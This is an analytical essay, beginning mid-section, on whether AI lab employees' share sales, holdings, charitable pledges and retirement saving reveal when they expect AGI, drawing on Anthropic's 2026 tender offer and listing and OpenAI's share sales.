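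| Accountant | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| Engineer | 80% | 30% | 20% | 28% | 0% |

The accountant doubts that AGI is near but thinks the company sells a good product, and should keep as many shares as the researcher. The engineer has the same timeline as the researcher but expects a rival to build AGI first, and should sell everything. An outsider who sees only what these three people sell therefore gets almost no evidence about whether they think AGI is near, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

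### Why AGI might not make shareholders rich

The engineer's view is reasonable. Anthropic's shares more than tripled between its tender offer in April 2026 and its listing in November, while OpenAI's valuation rose by about half between March and November. Staff at both companies were watching the same progress in AI, but their gains depended heavily on which company's shares they owned.

Altman wrote of OpenAI in July 2026 that "we did not have our best last 12 months ever" and said this was mostly his fault, CTech reported. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had struggled early in the year with AI agents that write code, a market where Anthropic's Claude Code was prominent, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. The strength of a rival's agents could have led a researcher at OpenAI both to expect AGI sooner and to think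 less of the company's shares.

Investors have also become more cautious about OpenAI. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but later reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time, according to a Financial Times report relayed by finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie als Massstab* (2026). An adviser to wealthy people told the newspaper that none of his clients were interested, which had never happened before with an AI lab. One explanation is OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss, which was about $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

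A company that spends this much has to keep raising money, often by issuing new shares. If OpenAI's total value tripled while the number of shares doubled, each existing share would rise by only 50%. AGI may require very large amounts of computing power, so the companies that build it could be the ones that dilute their early shareholders most. Spending can hurt shareholders in other ways too. SpaceX's shares fell in August after it reported that quarterly capital spending had jumped sixfold to $18.4 billion, mostly for AI, even though its other results beat analysts' expectations.

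If several labs built AGI within a few months of each other, competition might also push prices down until AI work cost little more than the electricity and chips it required. Customers would then gain enormously while the labs made ordinary profits. Governments could tax the profits heavily, take over the leading company or forbid it to sell its most capable models.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI's equity and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If it used those rights, everyone else would own a smaller percentage of the company. The nonprofit was founded to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, so its board might also decide to limit profits or give some of the technology away. An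 employee who takes that mission seriously has a reason to doubt that AGI will make the shares rise sharply.

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had left OpenAI to found Anthropic before the SoftBank sale of December 2024. Goldman noted that they appeared to meet the sale's conditions for selling any OpenAI shares they still owned. Anthropic would not say whether any of its staff were taking part. If the three did sell, hardly anyone would conclude that they doubted AGI was near, because they more likely preferred to bet on their own company.

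Shares can also do well without AGI. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. Someone who thinks AGI is 30 years away but believes that forecast could sensibly keep a lot of shares.

### The missing figure

The most useful missing figure is the share of sellable stock that each group of staff sold. In October 2025, staff sold about 64% of the amount OpenAI allowed, but outsiders don't know whether AI researchers sold a larger or smaller share than accountants, lawyers and salespeople, or how current staff compared with former staff.

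Comparing groups of staff would remove many of the motives that make the total hard to interpret. Researchers and salespeople in the October sale faced the same price, deadline and personal cap, and probably had similar worries about when they could next sell. Suppose the average researcher sold 50% of what she was allowed to sell and the average salesperson 75%. In the simple model above, if none of them had other wealth, the researchers would be putting the chance of the shares tripling about 16 percentage points higher than the salespeople did.

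The sale included enough people for this comparison to work. If individual percentages typically differed from the group average by 35 points, the averages of two groups of 300 people would differ by about 3 points through luck alone, so a 25-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The averages would have to count each person equally, because 75 people account for a third of the money and a few early employees could otherwise determine the result. The comparison should also match people who joined in the same year, since long-serving staff have had more chances to sell and may already have plenty of cash.

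Such a figure would still measure confidence in OpenAI rather than belief in AGI. Outsiders could learn more if they also knew what sellers bought with the money. Sellers who buy shares in chipmakers and rival labs still expect AI to do well, while those who buy long-term government bonds probably don't expect a boom. An anonymous survey of staff timelines, matched to the sale records, would be better still.

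OpenAI presumably already has the sales figures, because it had to check who was eligible and how much each person could sell. It must publish a prospectus before it lists, but Anthropic's did not break down sales this way, and OpenAI's may not either.

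## Does holding shares show that lab staff expect AGI soon?

In April 2026 Anthropic's staff had a chance to sell shares, and they seem to have sold fewer than investors wanted to buy. Seven months later the shares they kept were worth more than three times as much. Keeping those shares is not good evidence that staff expected AGI soon, because they could not have sold most of them. Keeping the rest meant turning down cash, but it was a reasonable bet on a company whose sales were growing very fast, and a person could make that bet without any opinion about AGI.

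### The April tender offer

In February 2026 Anthropic was planning to let some employees sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). This pre-money valuation excluded the cash that new investors were about to put in. Their funding round closed that month at $380 billion with the cash included. The investors paid the equivalent of $25.91 a share, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, and staff who sold in April received the same price.

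The year before, Anthropic had held a smaller sale in which it bought the shares itself, at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Current and former staff with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. By April 2026, shares sold for $2 million in that deal were worth about $9 million. Staff deciding whether to sell in the new offer had seen colleagues miss out on that gain, which could make them reluctant to sell whatever they thought about AGI.

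The 2026 offer was open to selected shareholders, including current and former employees, IBTimes UK reports. Investors had reportedly lined up as much as $6 billion, and shareholders sold them about $4.66 billion of shares, or about 78% of that amount. The sellers included Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and her husband Holden Karnofsky, as well as ordinary staff, according to Protos.

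Many employees had nothing to sell, because most RSUs could not vest until the listing. The sellers were presumably mostly people who had joined early enough to receive options or shares. Part of the gap between $4.66 billion and $6 billion may therefore be due to employees having no shares to sell, rather than choosing to hold them.

The $6 billion limit was also small compared with what staff owned. It would have paid for about 230 million shares. If a share was worth about $60 at the end of June, the $50.1 billion of options that staff could already exercise covered nearly 900 million shares. So even if investors had bought every share they wanted, all from staff, employees as a group would still have kept most of theirs.

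### What holding earned

Anthropic split its shares ten for one in September 2026, so the table divides earlier prices by ten. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists the May price as $589.01, or $58.90 adjusted for the split.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Price per share | Value of the company | What $1 of shares kept in April had become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Tender offer | $25.91 | $380 billion | $1.00 |
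| May | Funding round | $58.90 | $965 billion | $2.27 |
| 30 September | Board's estimate | $71.43 | About $1.2 trillion | $2.76 |
| 18 November | Listing price | $83.00 | About $1.5 trillion | $3.20 |
| 19 November | First public trade | $111.50 | About $2 trillion | $4.30 |
| 24 November | Close of trading | $81.91 | About $1.5 trillion | $3.16 |

The people who sold in April received $4.66 billion for shares that would have been worth $14.9 billion at the listing price, about $10.3 billion more.

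Comparing valuations would exaggerate the gain on each share, because Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and the listing, from $380 billion to $1.5 trillion, while its share price rose only 3.2-fold. Part of the increase in valuation was money that investors paid for new shares, and Anthropic also promised more shares to its staff. Dividing the February valuation by the share price gives about 14.7 billion shares. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* gives about 18.1 billion at the listing, an increase of about 24%, on a fully diluted basis, which includes options, RSUs and other commitments. Only about 13.2 billion shares existed after the listing, and on that count the company was worth $1.1 trillion.

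The price rose because Anthropic's sales grew, not because investors paid more per dollar of sales. In February they valued the company at about 83 times its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. In late November it was worth roughly 40 times its sales over the past year, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Investors who had become convinced that AGI was close would probably have paid more per dollar of sales, although slower growth could have hidden some of that increase. The people who kept their shares in April gained mostly because the business was growing very fast.

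### What staff have sold since the listing

In August The Information reported, in *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*, that Anthropic was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the IPO. Only the founders ended up doing so. Other staff had to wait for the first public trade, when 10% of their holdings were released. Another 35% will be released after Anthropic's annual results, and the rest by 17 May 2027, according to Bercea.

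After those two releases, most staff must sell through pre-scheduled plans, which they can set up only during a five-day window around each quarterly results announcement, according to a wealth adviser cited in Mint. An engineer who decides to sell the day after a window closes would wait about three months for the next one, then two more months to sell if the 60-day delay applies to her. An outsider who saw her holding shares during those five months would be wrong to think she wanted to keep them.

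The first-day release covered up to 315 million shares. If that was 10% of the shares held by directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, excluding the founders, the group held about 3.15 billion shares, worth about $260 billion at the listing price. This is close to the $232 billion that Compton reported for employees alone. If everyone had sold their full 10% on the first day, they would have added about a third to the 980 million shares in the offering.

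Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 315 million shares staff sold, because ordinary staff don't have to report their trades. By 26 November, none of Anthropic's eight officers and directors had reported a sale on the market, according to Novaknown. One director, Chris Liddell, had bought 60,240 shares at the listing price of $83, for about $5 million. Buying with one's own money is normally better evidence of confidence than not selling, but orders for the offering had reached about six times the number of shares available, so anyone who received shares at the listing price could expect a quick profit.

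The share price doesn't show whether staff sold all of their 10% or almost none of it. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, then fell to $88.91 the next day and $81.91 on 24 November. On the second day, Gulf News reported growing fears of heavy insider selling. But the fall could also have come from the American stock market, which had just dropped for six days in a row, or from clients of the banks who had received shares at $83 and could sell them at a large profit when trading opened.

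Even the 10% that employees could sell on the first day was a lot of money for many of them. Estimates from a marketplace for private shares, reported by Mint, suggest that about 2,800 of Anthropic's 5,300 staff held equity worth more than $10 million, and nearly 600 held more than $100 million. If the estimates are right, the typical employee could have sold more than $1 million of shares that day, before tax and assuming all their equity had vested. The typical home in San Francisco sold for $1.7 million in October. Employees may also be able to borrow against their shares to buy a house. Someone who has sold a tenth of her shares and borrowed against the rest may keep them because she has no pressing need for more cash.

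### The founders' 1.4%

Existing shareholders sold 23.65 million shares in the listing at $83 each, all of them from the seven co-founders. 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus, names them as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each sold 3,378,378 shares, for a total of 23,648,646.

Each founder received about $280 million before fees and tax, and kept between 239 and 242 million shares. Together they sold about 1.4% of their roughly 1.7 billion shares. Dario Amodei reported after the sale that he still held 202.8 million shares and RSUs directly and 35.9 million through trusts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. At the listing price, his remaining holdings were worth about $19.8 billion.

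Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares, probably because they had agreed to sell about $250 million of stock each. Anthropic first offered its shares to investors at $70 to $78, and at the midpoint of $74, that many shares would have brought in $249,999,972. The founders seem to have kept the number of shares when the price went up. They may well disagree about when AGI will arrive, but because they all sold the same amount, the sale can't show which of them has the shortest timeline.

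The founders were not reacting to the fall in the shares when they sold, although Tangermann presented them as cashing out while the shares fell. Their sale was already part of the offering on 10 November, nine days before trading began, and they received a price that the company and its banks had fixed before the public could trade.

It is also unremarkable that the founders kept 98.6% of their shares. Trying to sell half of them in the listing would probably have frightened off buyers, and the founders have agreed not to sell more for months. They can sell up to 29% of what they hold after the first-quarter 2027 results, or by mid-May if those are late, and most of the rest by November 2027.

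Founders commonly keep shares to keep control of their companies, but this reason applies less at Anthropic. Elon Musk can say that he needs his shares to control his companies. Anthropic's founders get their control from a single special share, held by their joint company, that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. According to Anthropic's prospectus, this share has no economic rights. The founders' control therefore doesn't depend on owning billions of dollars of ordinary shares. Their control is limited, though, because that vote elects only three of the seven directors, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, and a separate trust elects the other four.

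So if the founders still own most of their ordinary shares in 2028, a wish to keep control won't explain it. But they may be holding shares they plan to give away, since all seven have said they intend to give away 80% of their equity.

### Why else would staff keep their shares?

At the time of the April tender offer, Anthropic staff had a good chance of being able to sell later at a higher price. The company confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the regulator on 1 June, and employees who had guessed that a listing was coming could expect a public market within a year or so. They had less reason to sell at the first opportunity than OpenAI's staff, whose own listing has been delayed into 2027.

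Anthropic staff could also see how fast the business was growing. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, about 14 times the figure a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 between September 2025 and September 2026. The public learned most of this in October, but salespeople, and engineers trying to find enough computing power for these customers, could have seen much of it in April. This growth would have given even staff who thought AGI was impossible a very good reason to keep their shares.

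Staff can expect Anthropic's revenue to grow without expecting AGI, because a company can sell a lot of software long before AI can do nearly all intellectual work. By the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, and most people still had their jobs. The two expectations are somewhat related, though, since revenue may have grown because Claude models could do more work, and Anthropic's core plan, as thezvi reads it, is to have AI improve AI.

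Analysts with no stated view on AGI also thought the shares were worth having. On the day of the listing, the investment bank Needham recommended buying them and set a target price of $150, 81% above the listing price of $83 (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Three other brokers stayed positive when the shares fell below $83 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). An employee could have kept her shares simply because she agreed with these analysts.

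Tax affects the two kinds of equity differently. An employee who exercises an option and sells the share at once generally pays income tax on the gain. With some options, she can pay the lower long-term rate if she keeps the share for more than a year and meets other conditions. At the top federal rates, the tax saving makes waiting worthwhile unless she expects the gain to shrink by more than about a fifth. To wait, though, she must find the money to exercise the option, and she may owe some tax before she has sold anything.

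RSUs are a clearer test. The employee owes income tax on the value of the shares when she receives them, whether or not she sells, so selling that day costs her almost no extra tax. If she keeps them, she is doing much the same as someone who receives a cash bonus and spends it all on Anthropic stock. Few people would do that with most of their savings unless they thought highly of the company or had never got round to selling. In November, this test could be applied to only a tenth of the shares held by Anthropic's staff.

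Employees may also hold shares out of loyalty, which is hard to measure. The company organises tender offers and can see who sells, so an employee with private doubts may keep her shares to avoid looking as if she has lost faith. Employees who believe in Anthropic's mission may also enjoy owning part of the company. Others may be keeping shares to donate, since Anthropic matches such gifts.

### Why confidence in the company is a poor guide to a date

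Someone who keeps most of her wealth in one company's shares, though she could sell freely and has no tax reason to wait, probably expects them to do very well. It is much harder to infer from this when she expects AGI, partly because she may be planning to hold for only a few months.

Two hypothetical employees are deciding in April 2026 whether to keep their shares until November. One thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within five years, and the other thinks there is a 50% chance within 20. If the yearly chance stays constant, the first should put the chance of AGI by November at about 8% and the second at about 2%. If AGI would triple the share price, that difference makes the first employee's expected return about 12 percentage points higher than the second's. The shares actually rose 220%. A modest disagreement about Anthropic's sales would have mattered more to their decisions than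 a fourfold disagreement about the date of AGI.

A short timeline could also give the first employee a sensible reason to hold if they expect other investors to notice AI's progress and bid up the shares well before AGI arrives. But that also depends on a forecast about investors. Someone who thought AGI was decades away, but expected investors to overpay for the shares soon, would hold for the same reason and plan to sell to them.

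The longer employees plan to hold their shares, the more their timelines affect their expected returns. If the two employees planned to hold for five years, the first would put the chance of AGI in that time at 50% and the second at about 16%. With the same assumption about the price, the gap between their expected returns would grow from 12 percentage points to about 68. So an employee who keeps her shares for years when she could sell them gives stronger evidence of a short timeline than one who passed up a single tender offer.

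However, holding for that long also depends on whether staff expect money to be useful after AGI, because those who don't should sell before it arrives. If a researcher still holds her shares in 2030, the most likely explanations are that she expects AGI soon and trusts that property rights will survive it, or that she doesn't expect AGI soon and likes the company. Researchers who expect AGI to bring abundance or extinction would already have sold, although their timelines might be the shortest.

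Investors can hold Anthropic's shares for many reasons. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron, bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the listing, at the same $83. According to Zinner, five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so they have an interest in keeping a large customer well funded. It would make little sense to infer Micron's AGI timeline from its purchase. An employee has different motives, but she also depends on Anthropic for her income, and she had far less choice than Micron about owning the shares.

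The earliest useful evidence from Anthropic's staff will come after May 2027, when the lock-up no longer limits how much they can sell. A researcher who had bought a house and paid the tax on her RSUs but still kept nearly all her shares would be showing a lot of confidence in the company. We would have to watch her hold them for several more years to tell whether she also expected AGI soon, and by then we would have better evidence about AGI than her shares.

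## What do pledges to give wealth away show?

The pledges by Anthropic's founders and employees seem to be weak evidence that they expect AGI soon. The founders have promised to give away most of their shares, and about half of the employees have pledged some of theirs. Someone who expected money to be useless by 2031 would lose little by donating billions, but the founders can change their minds, and the employees' gifts cost them so little that many people who doubt AGI is near would make them too. How quickly the money reaches charities, and which ones, could be better evidence.

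### The founders' 80%

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give 80% of their equity in the company to philanthropic causes. At the listing price, the pledges totaled $112 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom.

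A founder who kept the pledge would still be very rich. Dario Amodei's remaining shares were worth about $19.8 billion when Anthropic listed, so giving away 80% of them would leave him with about $4 billion. He would also keep his influence, because founders have a say in the special controlling share as long as they hold at least 2% of the Class A (ordinary) shares they had at the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

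Amodei explained the pledge in a January 2026 essay about the risks of AI. He argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". His warning suggests he expects money to keep its value for some time, because it would hardly matter who owned the shares if they were about to become worthless.

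His reason is much weaker evidence of when he expects AGI. In November 2026 seven people owned nearly $140 billion of one company, although AI could not yet do nearly all intellectual work. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could see that and share his worry.

### The employee match

When employees donate their shares, Anthropic donates some of its own. In 2022 its job advertisements offered three shares for each one donated, on up to half of an employee's equity. It later cut this to one for one, reportedly on up to a quarter of the equity. According to Protos, the lower rate applies to anyone whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024. Earlier recruits reportedly kept the higher rate.

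About half of Anthropic's employees take part, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026). Canelakes reports that TechCrunch estimated employees have pledged about $23 billion of shares, which would bring in about $53 billion of matching shares at $95 each. Those figures imply an average match of 2.3 to 1. If each pledged share brings in either three matching shares or one, about 65% of the pledged value gets the 3-to-1 match.

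However, most participants must have the lower match, because Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 2,650 people now participate. A minority of early recruits therefore seem to account for most of the money, so what "half the staff" do may be a poor guide to where the $23 billion came from.

Employees can't take back donated shares once they are transferred. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that employees had donated in August, and it paid the match in October with about 28 million non-voting shares. Employees who have pledged shares but not yet donated them have a strong reason to follow through, since Anthropic matches only shares they actually donate, but it is less clear whether the company could force them to.

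Pledging also brings influence inside the company. Anthropic gives employees Class E shares, which have no financial value but carry votes on certain matters. According to thezvi, the number of these shares depends almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, and employees and founders voting together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. An employee who cares how Anthropic is run could pledge for that reason alone.

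Some staff may have felt pressure to pledge before they were hired. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) reports that a former employee recalled an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, without knowing whether the job depended on it. If Anthropic prefers recruits who want to give their money away, a high participation rate partly reflects who it hired.

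### Donor-advised funds

An employee can donate shares before choosing a charity by giving them to a donor-advised fund, an account at an organisation that holds gifts and later makes grants to charities she recommends. She can't take the shares back, but she can deduct their market value from her taxable income that year. The fund sells the shares without paying tax on the gain.

Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so an irrevocable gift can stay in one for decades before it reaches a working charity. An outsider who reads that an employee has "given away" $10 million may not know whether any of it has reached such a charity.

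OpenAI has made such gifts harder than Anthropic has. Employees could not transfer their equity without the board's approval, according to CNBC's *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*. OpenAI let staff donate in 2021 and 2022 and made an exception for at least one person in 2023. Around the 2024 tender offer, managers told staff to expect another opportunity soon but then postponed it indefinitely. Friar said that a funding round and the company's restructuring had to come first.

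In November 2025, after an 18-month delay, OpenAI let current and former staff donate vested equity, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). OpenAI said it had held back because it wanted to keep control of who owned its shares. CNBC suggested the company may also have worried that employees would give shares to AI safety groups opposed to its commercial plans. Once donations were allowed, staff had only a short time to decide how much to give.

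For about three years, the lack of share donations from OpenAI's staff was almost no evidence of what they believed. Employees raised the issue repeatedly in company meetings and on Slack, which suggests that many wanted to give. They could have sold shares in a tender offer and donated the cash, but they would usually have had to pay tax on the gain first.

Mint's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket* reports that some employees who sold $30 million of shares in October 2025 put their remaining shares in donor-advised funds. A seller who had $100 million of shares before the sale would have given away $70 million and kept perhaps $19 million after tax. She would also have given up any personal profit if OpenAI built AGI, which is an odd choice for someone who thinks the owners of AI companies will dominate the world afterwards. But $19 million is plenty to live on for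 the rest of an ordinary lifetime, so the gift fits a long timeline at least as well as a short one.

### How little it costs to give

Suppose an early Anthropic employee in California, taxed at the top rates, sells $100 of shares that she has owned for more than a year and got for almost nothing. She pays 20% in federal capital gains tax, 3.8% in a federal tax on investment income and 13.3% to California, a total of 37.1%, so she keeps about $63. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that needs checking against better sources, also puts the tax saved by donating at about 37%.

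If she donates the shares, she gives up that $63, and charities receive much more:

| What she does with $100 of shares | Charities receive | She gives up | Cost to her of each dollar received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells and donates the cash | $63 | $63 | $1.00 |
| Donates with no match | $100 | $63 | $0.63 |
| Donates with a 1-to-1 match | $200 | $63 | $0.32 |
| Donates with a 3-to-1 match | $400 | $63 | $0.16 |

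The tax deduction makes giving even cheaper. If it saves her $20, her $400 gift costs her $43, or about 11 cents per dollar given. The law limits how much of a year's income such deductions can cover, so someone giving away most of a fortune may not be able to use all of them.

Giving costs more for employees with newly vested RSUs, because they owe income tax on the shares even if they donate them. Before the deduction, giving $100 of shares costs them about $100. With a 1-to-1 match, each dollar a charity receives costs them 50 cents, about three times what it costs the early employee. Most of this difference comes from when Anthropic hired each employee and how it paid them.

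When giving a charity a dollar costs an employee 16 cents, the decision depends mainly on whether the employee cares about charity at all. Suppose an employee would otherwise save the money for old age. If he doubts that AGI is near, he should donate when he values a charity's dollar at more than 16 cents of his own. A colleague who sees a 50% chance that her savings will become useless should donate when she values a charity's dollar at more than 8 cents, as long as the charity spends the money before AGI. Their timelines lead to different choices only if they value a charity's dollar at between 8 and 16 cents.

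Few people may value a charity's dollar at between 8 and 16 cents. If 5% of staff do, and another 60% value it at more than 16 cents, then 65% of the believers and 60% of the sceptics will donate. The likelihood ratio is about 1.08, so an outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that someone had a short timeline would raise it to 52% on learning that she had donated.

Anthropic's match makes gifts so cheap for its staff that they are much weaker evidence of what staff believe. Without the match, the cut-offs would rise to 63 cents for the sceptic and 32 cents for the believer. If 10% of staff value a charity's dollar at more than 63 cents and another 10% at between 32 and 63 cents, then 20% of the believers would give, but only 10% of the sceptics. A gift would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise the outsider's estimate from 50% to 67%.

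Anthropic could check how much its donation match affects giving by comparing people whose offer letters arrived just before 17 May 2024 with people whose letters arrived just after. The two groups probably had much the same views about AGI, but the company offered them very different matching terms. If far fewer of the later group donate, the match explains much of the giving.

### Giving now or later

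An employee who has put money in a donor-advised fund still has to decide when to grant it to charities. Her AGI timeline should affect this decision much more than it affected the gift, because most of the ordinary motives that make share sales hard to interpret no longer apply. She has already received the tax deduction, and she can no longer spend the money on a house or leave it to her children.

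Suppose a lab employee wants to pay for AI safety research, which is only useful if it happens before AGI. She could give $100 now, or invest it at 7% a year and give $140 in five years. If she sees a 50% chance of AGI by then, the expected value of waiting is 0.5 × $140, or $70, so she should give now. A colleague who sees a 10% chance should wait, since 0.9 × $140 is $126. The two options are equal when the chance is about 29%.

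A donor with the same 50% forecast should wait if she wants to help people who lose their jobs to AGI, because they will need the money afterwards. She might even keep the fund in AI shares, which would be worth most in futures where many people are out of work. Her colleague in safety research should avoid that, because a big rise in AI shares might come too late to pay for the research.

Anthropic itself seems to be keeping money for later. It has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that might support nonprofits or directly pay particular groups, such as workers affected by AI. The company can add shares as its value rises and has not said when the fund will start paying out. According to the Associated Press, it said that "given the pace of AI progress, bolder approaches may be needed".

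Donors also have reasons to wait that are unrelated to AGI. Money invested in a fund grows tax-free, and donors may learn which charities work best. Charities may also struggle to use a large sum that arrives suddenly. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, has had to build a supply chain for phones costing about $15 each to reach many more people, the Utah broadcaster KSL reports. A careful donor who thought AGI was five years away might still wait a year for a charity like this to get ready.

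Donors can also have a reason to give soon that has nothing to do with AGI. Suppose a small charity will receive $2 million this year and $20 million next year, when Anthropic's listing lets its staff give more freely. An extra $100,000 would add 5% to the charity's budget this year but only 0.5% next year. If each doubling of the budget does about the same amount of good, the money would do about ten times as much good this year.

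This seems to be part of the thinking at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to the grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected much more funding for such work in future. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it wanted to "spend faster in response to these trends". An outsider who saw only the faster spending could easily mistake it for a bet on short timelines.

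### What the choice of charity reveals

Giving to AI safety is slightly better evidence of a short timeline than giving to global health. Someone who thinks AGI is 40 years away can still care about safety research, but probably finds it less urgent than someone who expects AGI in 2030 would. Giving cash to poor households makes sense under nearly any forecast, because the recipients benefit within weeks. Research on wild animal welfare, another cause that nonprofits expect AI money to support, may take decades to help many animals. A donor who chooses it seems to expect either a long wait before AGI or a future in which AGI puts the research to use.

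One reported gift from a founder fits badly with the idea that money will soon be useless. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that at least one of Anthropic's founders would donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. The children generally can't withdraw the money until they are 18, which for a baby born in 2026 means 2044.

But the same gift makes sense for a donor who expects AGI to destroy wages and make capital more valuable, because it gives children some capital before that happens. A founder of an AI company might also give to be on good terms with the government. The gift is evidence that the donor doesn't expect money to stop mattering soon, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

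Donors could make their choices much easier to interpret by explaining them in advance. An engineer might write in 2027 that she sees a 60% chance of AGI by 2031, that safety research will be useless after that, and that she is therefore emptying her fund within two years. If she then did so, few other explanations would fit. Amodei's stated reason for the founders' pledge is inequality, with no such deadline. Some large transfers have nothing to do with timing. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, their spokesperson said.

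### How fast is the money moving?

A simple model gives a rough idea of how fast a donor who believes AGI is coming should pay out her fund. Suppose she cares equally about every year before AGI, her grants will do no good after it, and each doubling of a year's grants does the same amount of good. She should then pay out a percentage of the fund each year equal to the chance of AGI arriving that year. That is about 13% a year if she sees a 50% chance of AGI within five years, or about 3.4% if she sees a 50% chance within 20 years.

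If employees gave everything in TechCrunch's estimate, including the matches, their funds would hold about $76 billion. Charities would receive nearly $10 billion in the first year if the funds paid out 13%, and about $2.6 billion if they paid out 3.4%. The difference should be easy to see, but fast payouts can have another cause, since many ordinary donors open these funds mainly to claim a deduction early and then empty them quickly. Fast payouts would suggest short timelines only if Anthropic's staff paid out faster than other newly rich technology workers.

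Employees have so far had the chance to donate only a small part of the money they pledged. In October, Anthropic gave 28 million shares to match employees' August donations. Those donations came to about 9 million shares if all of them were matched 3-to-1, or 28 million if none were. TechCrunch's $23 billion figure for employee pledges is about 242 million shares at $95 each, so the August donations were between 4% and 12% of the total pledged. Even these shares may still be in donor-advised funds, not yet passed on to other charities.

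Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so slow giving before then isn't evidence of long timelines. The founders each received roughly $280 million in cash in the listing, so they have less of an excuse for giving that money slowly. If they gave 80% of it to charities within a year, their pledge would look more sincere, but it wouldn't show when they expect AGI.

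People who work in philanthropy expect AI donors to give quickly. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, told reporters that people working in AI "are giving now" because they can see its effects. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and money can arrive at Daffy long before it reaches a charity. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks a sense of "extreme peril" and great promise should make AI donors feel more urgency than earlier donors did. He also says few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes.

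Anthropic's own gift to the San Francisco Foundation shows how much of a pledge can remain unspent at first. In November 2026 the company pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund there, to be spent on local nonprofits through 2027. The first grants, to a food bank and three other organisations, came to $500,000, or 1% of the total. That is a reasonable start for a gift only weeks old, and the rest should be spent within about a year, whereas employees' funds have no such deadline.

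## Are people who expect AGI soon saving for retirement?

Some people who expect AGI soon have stopped saving for retirement, but the best-known examples work outside the AI labs. The best evidence about lab staff is a pension filing from Anthropic, which shows that about nine in ten eligible employees had money in the company's retirement plan at the end of 2024. Anthropic enrolled them automatically and matched their first contributions dollar for dollar, so most people with short timelines would have been better off joining too. The high participation rate therefore doesn't mean that employees doubted AGI was near.

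### Who has stopped saving?

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, reported that Nate Soares doesn't put money into his 401(k) because, he said, "I just don't expect the world to be around". Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, gave Wong a similar reason. He expected that by the time he could draw a pension, machines would do everything, if people were still alive.

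Neither man is employed by a company that builds frontier AI, although Hendrycks has advised Musk's xAI. Both work full time on the risks of AI, so they are probably more worried than most people in the field. Tangermann retold the Atlantic story for Futurism as *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, a headline that could easily make a reader think of engineers at OpenAI.

In another story, a guest at a London party in the summer of 2022 wrote that an alignment researcher there told him none of the researcher's colleagues took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The guest did not name the employer, which could have been a lab, a university or a charity. He published the story more than a year after the party and warned that his memory was only so-so.

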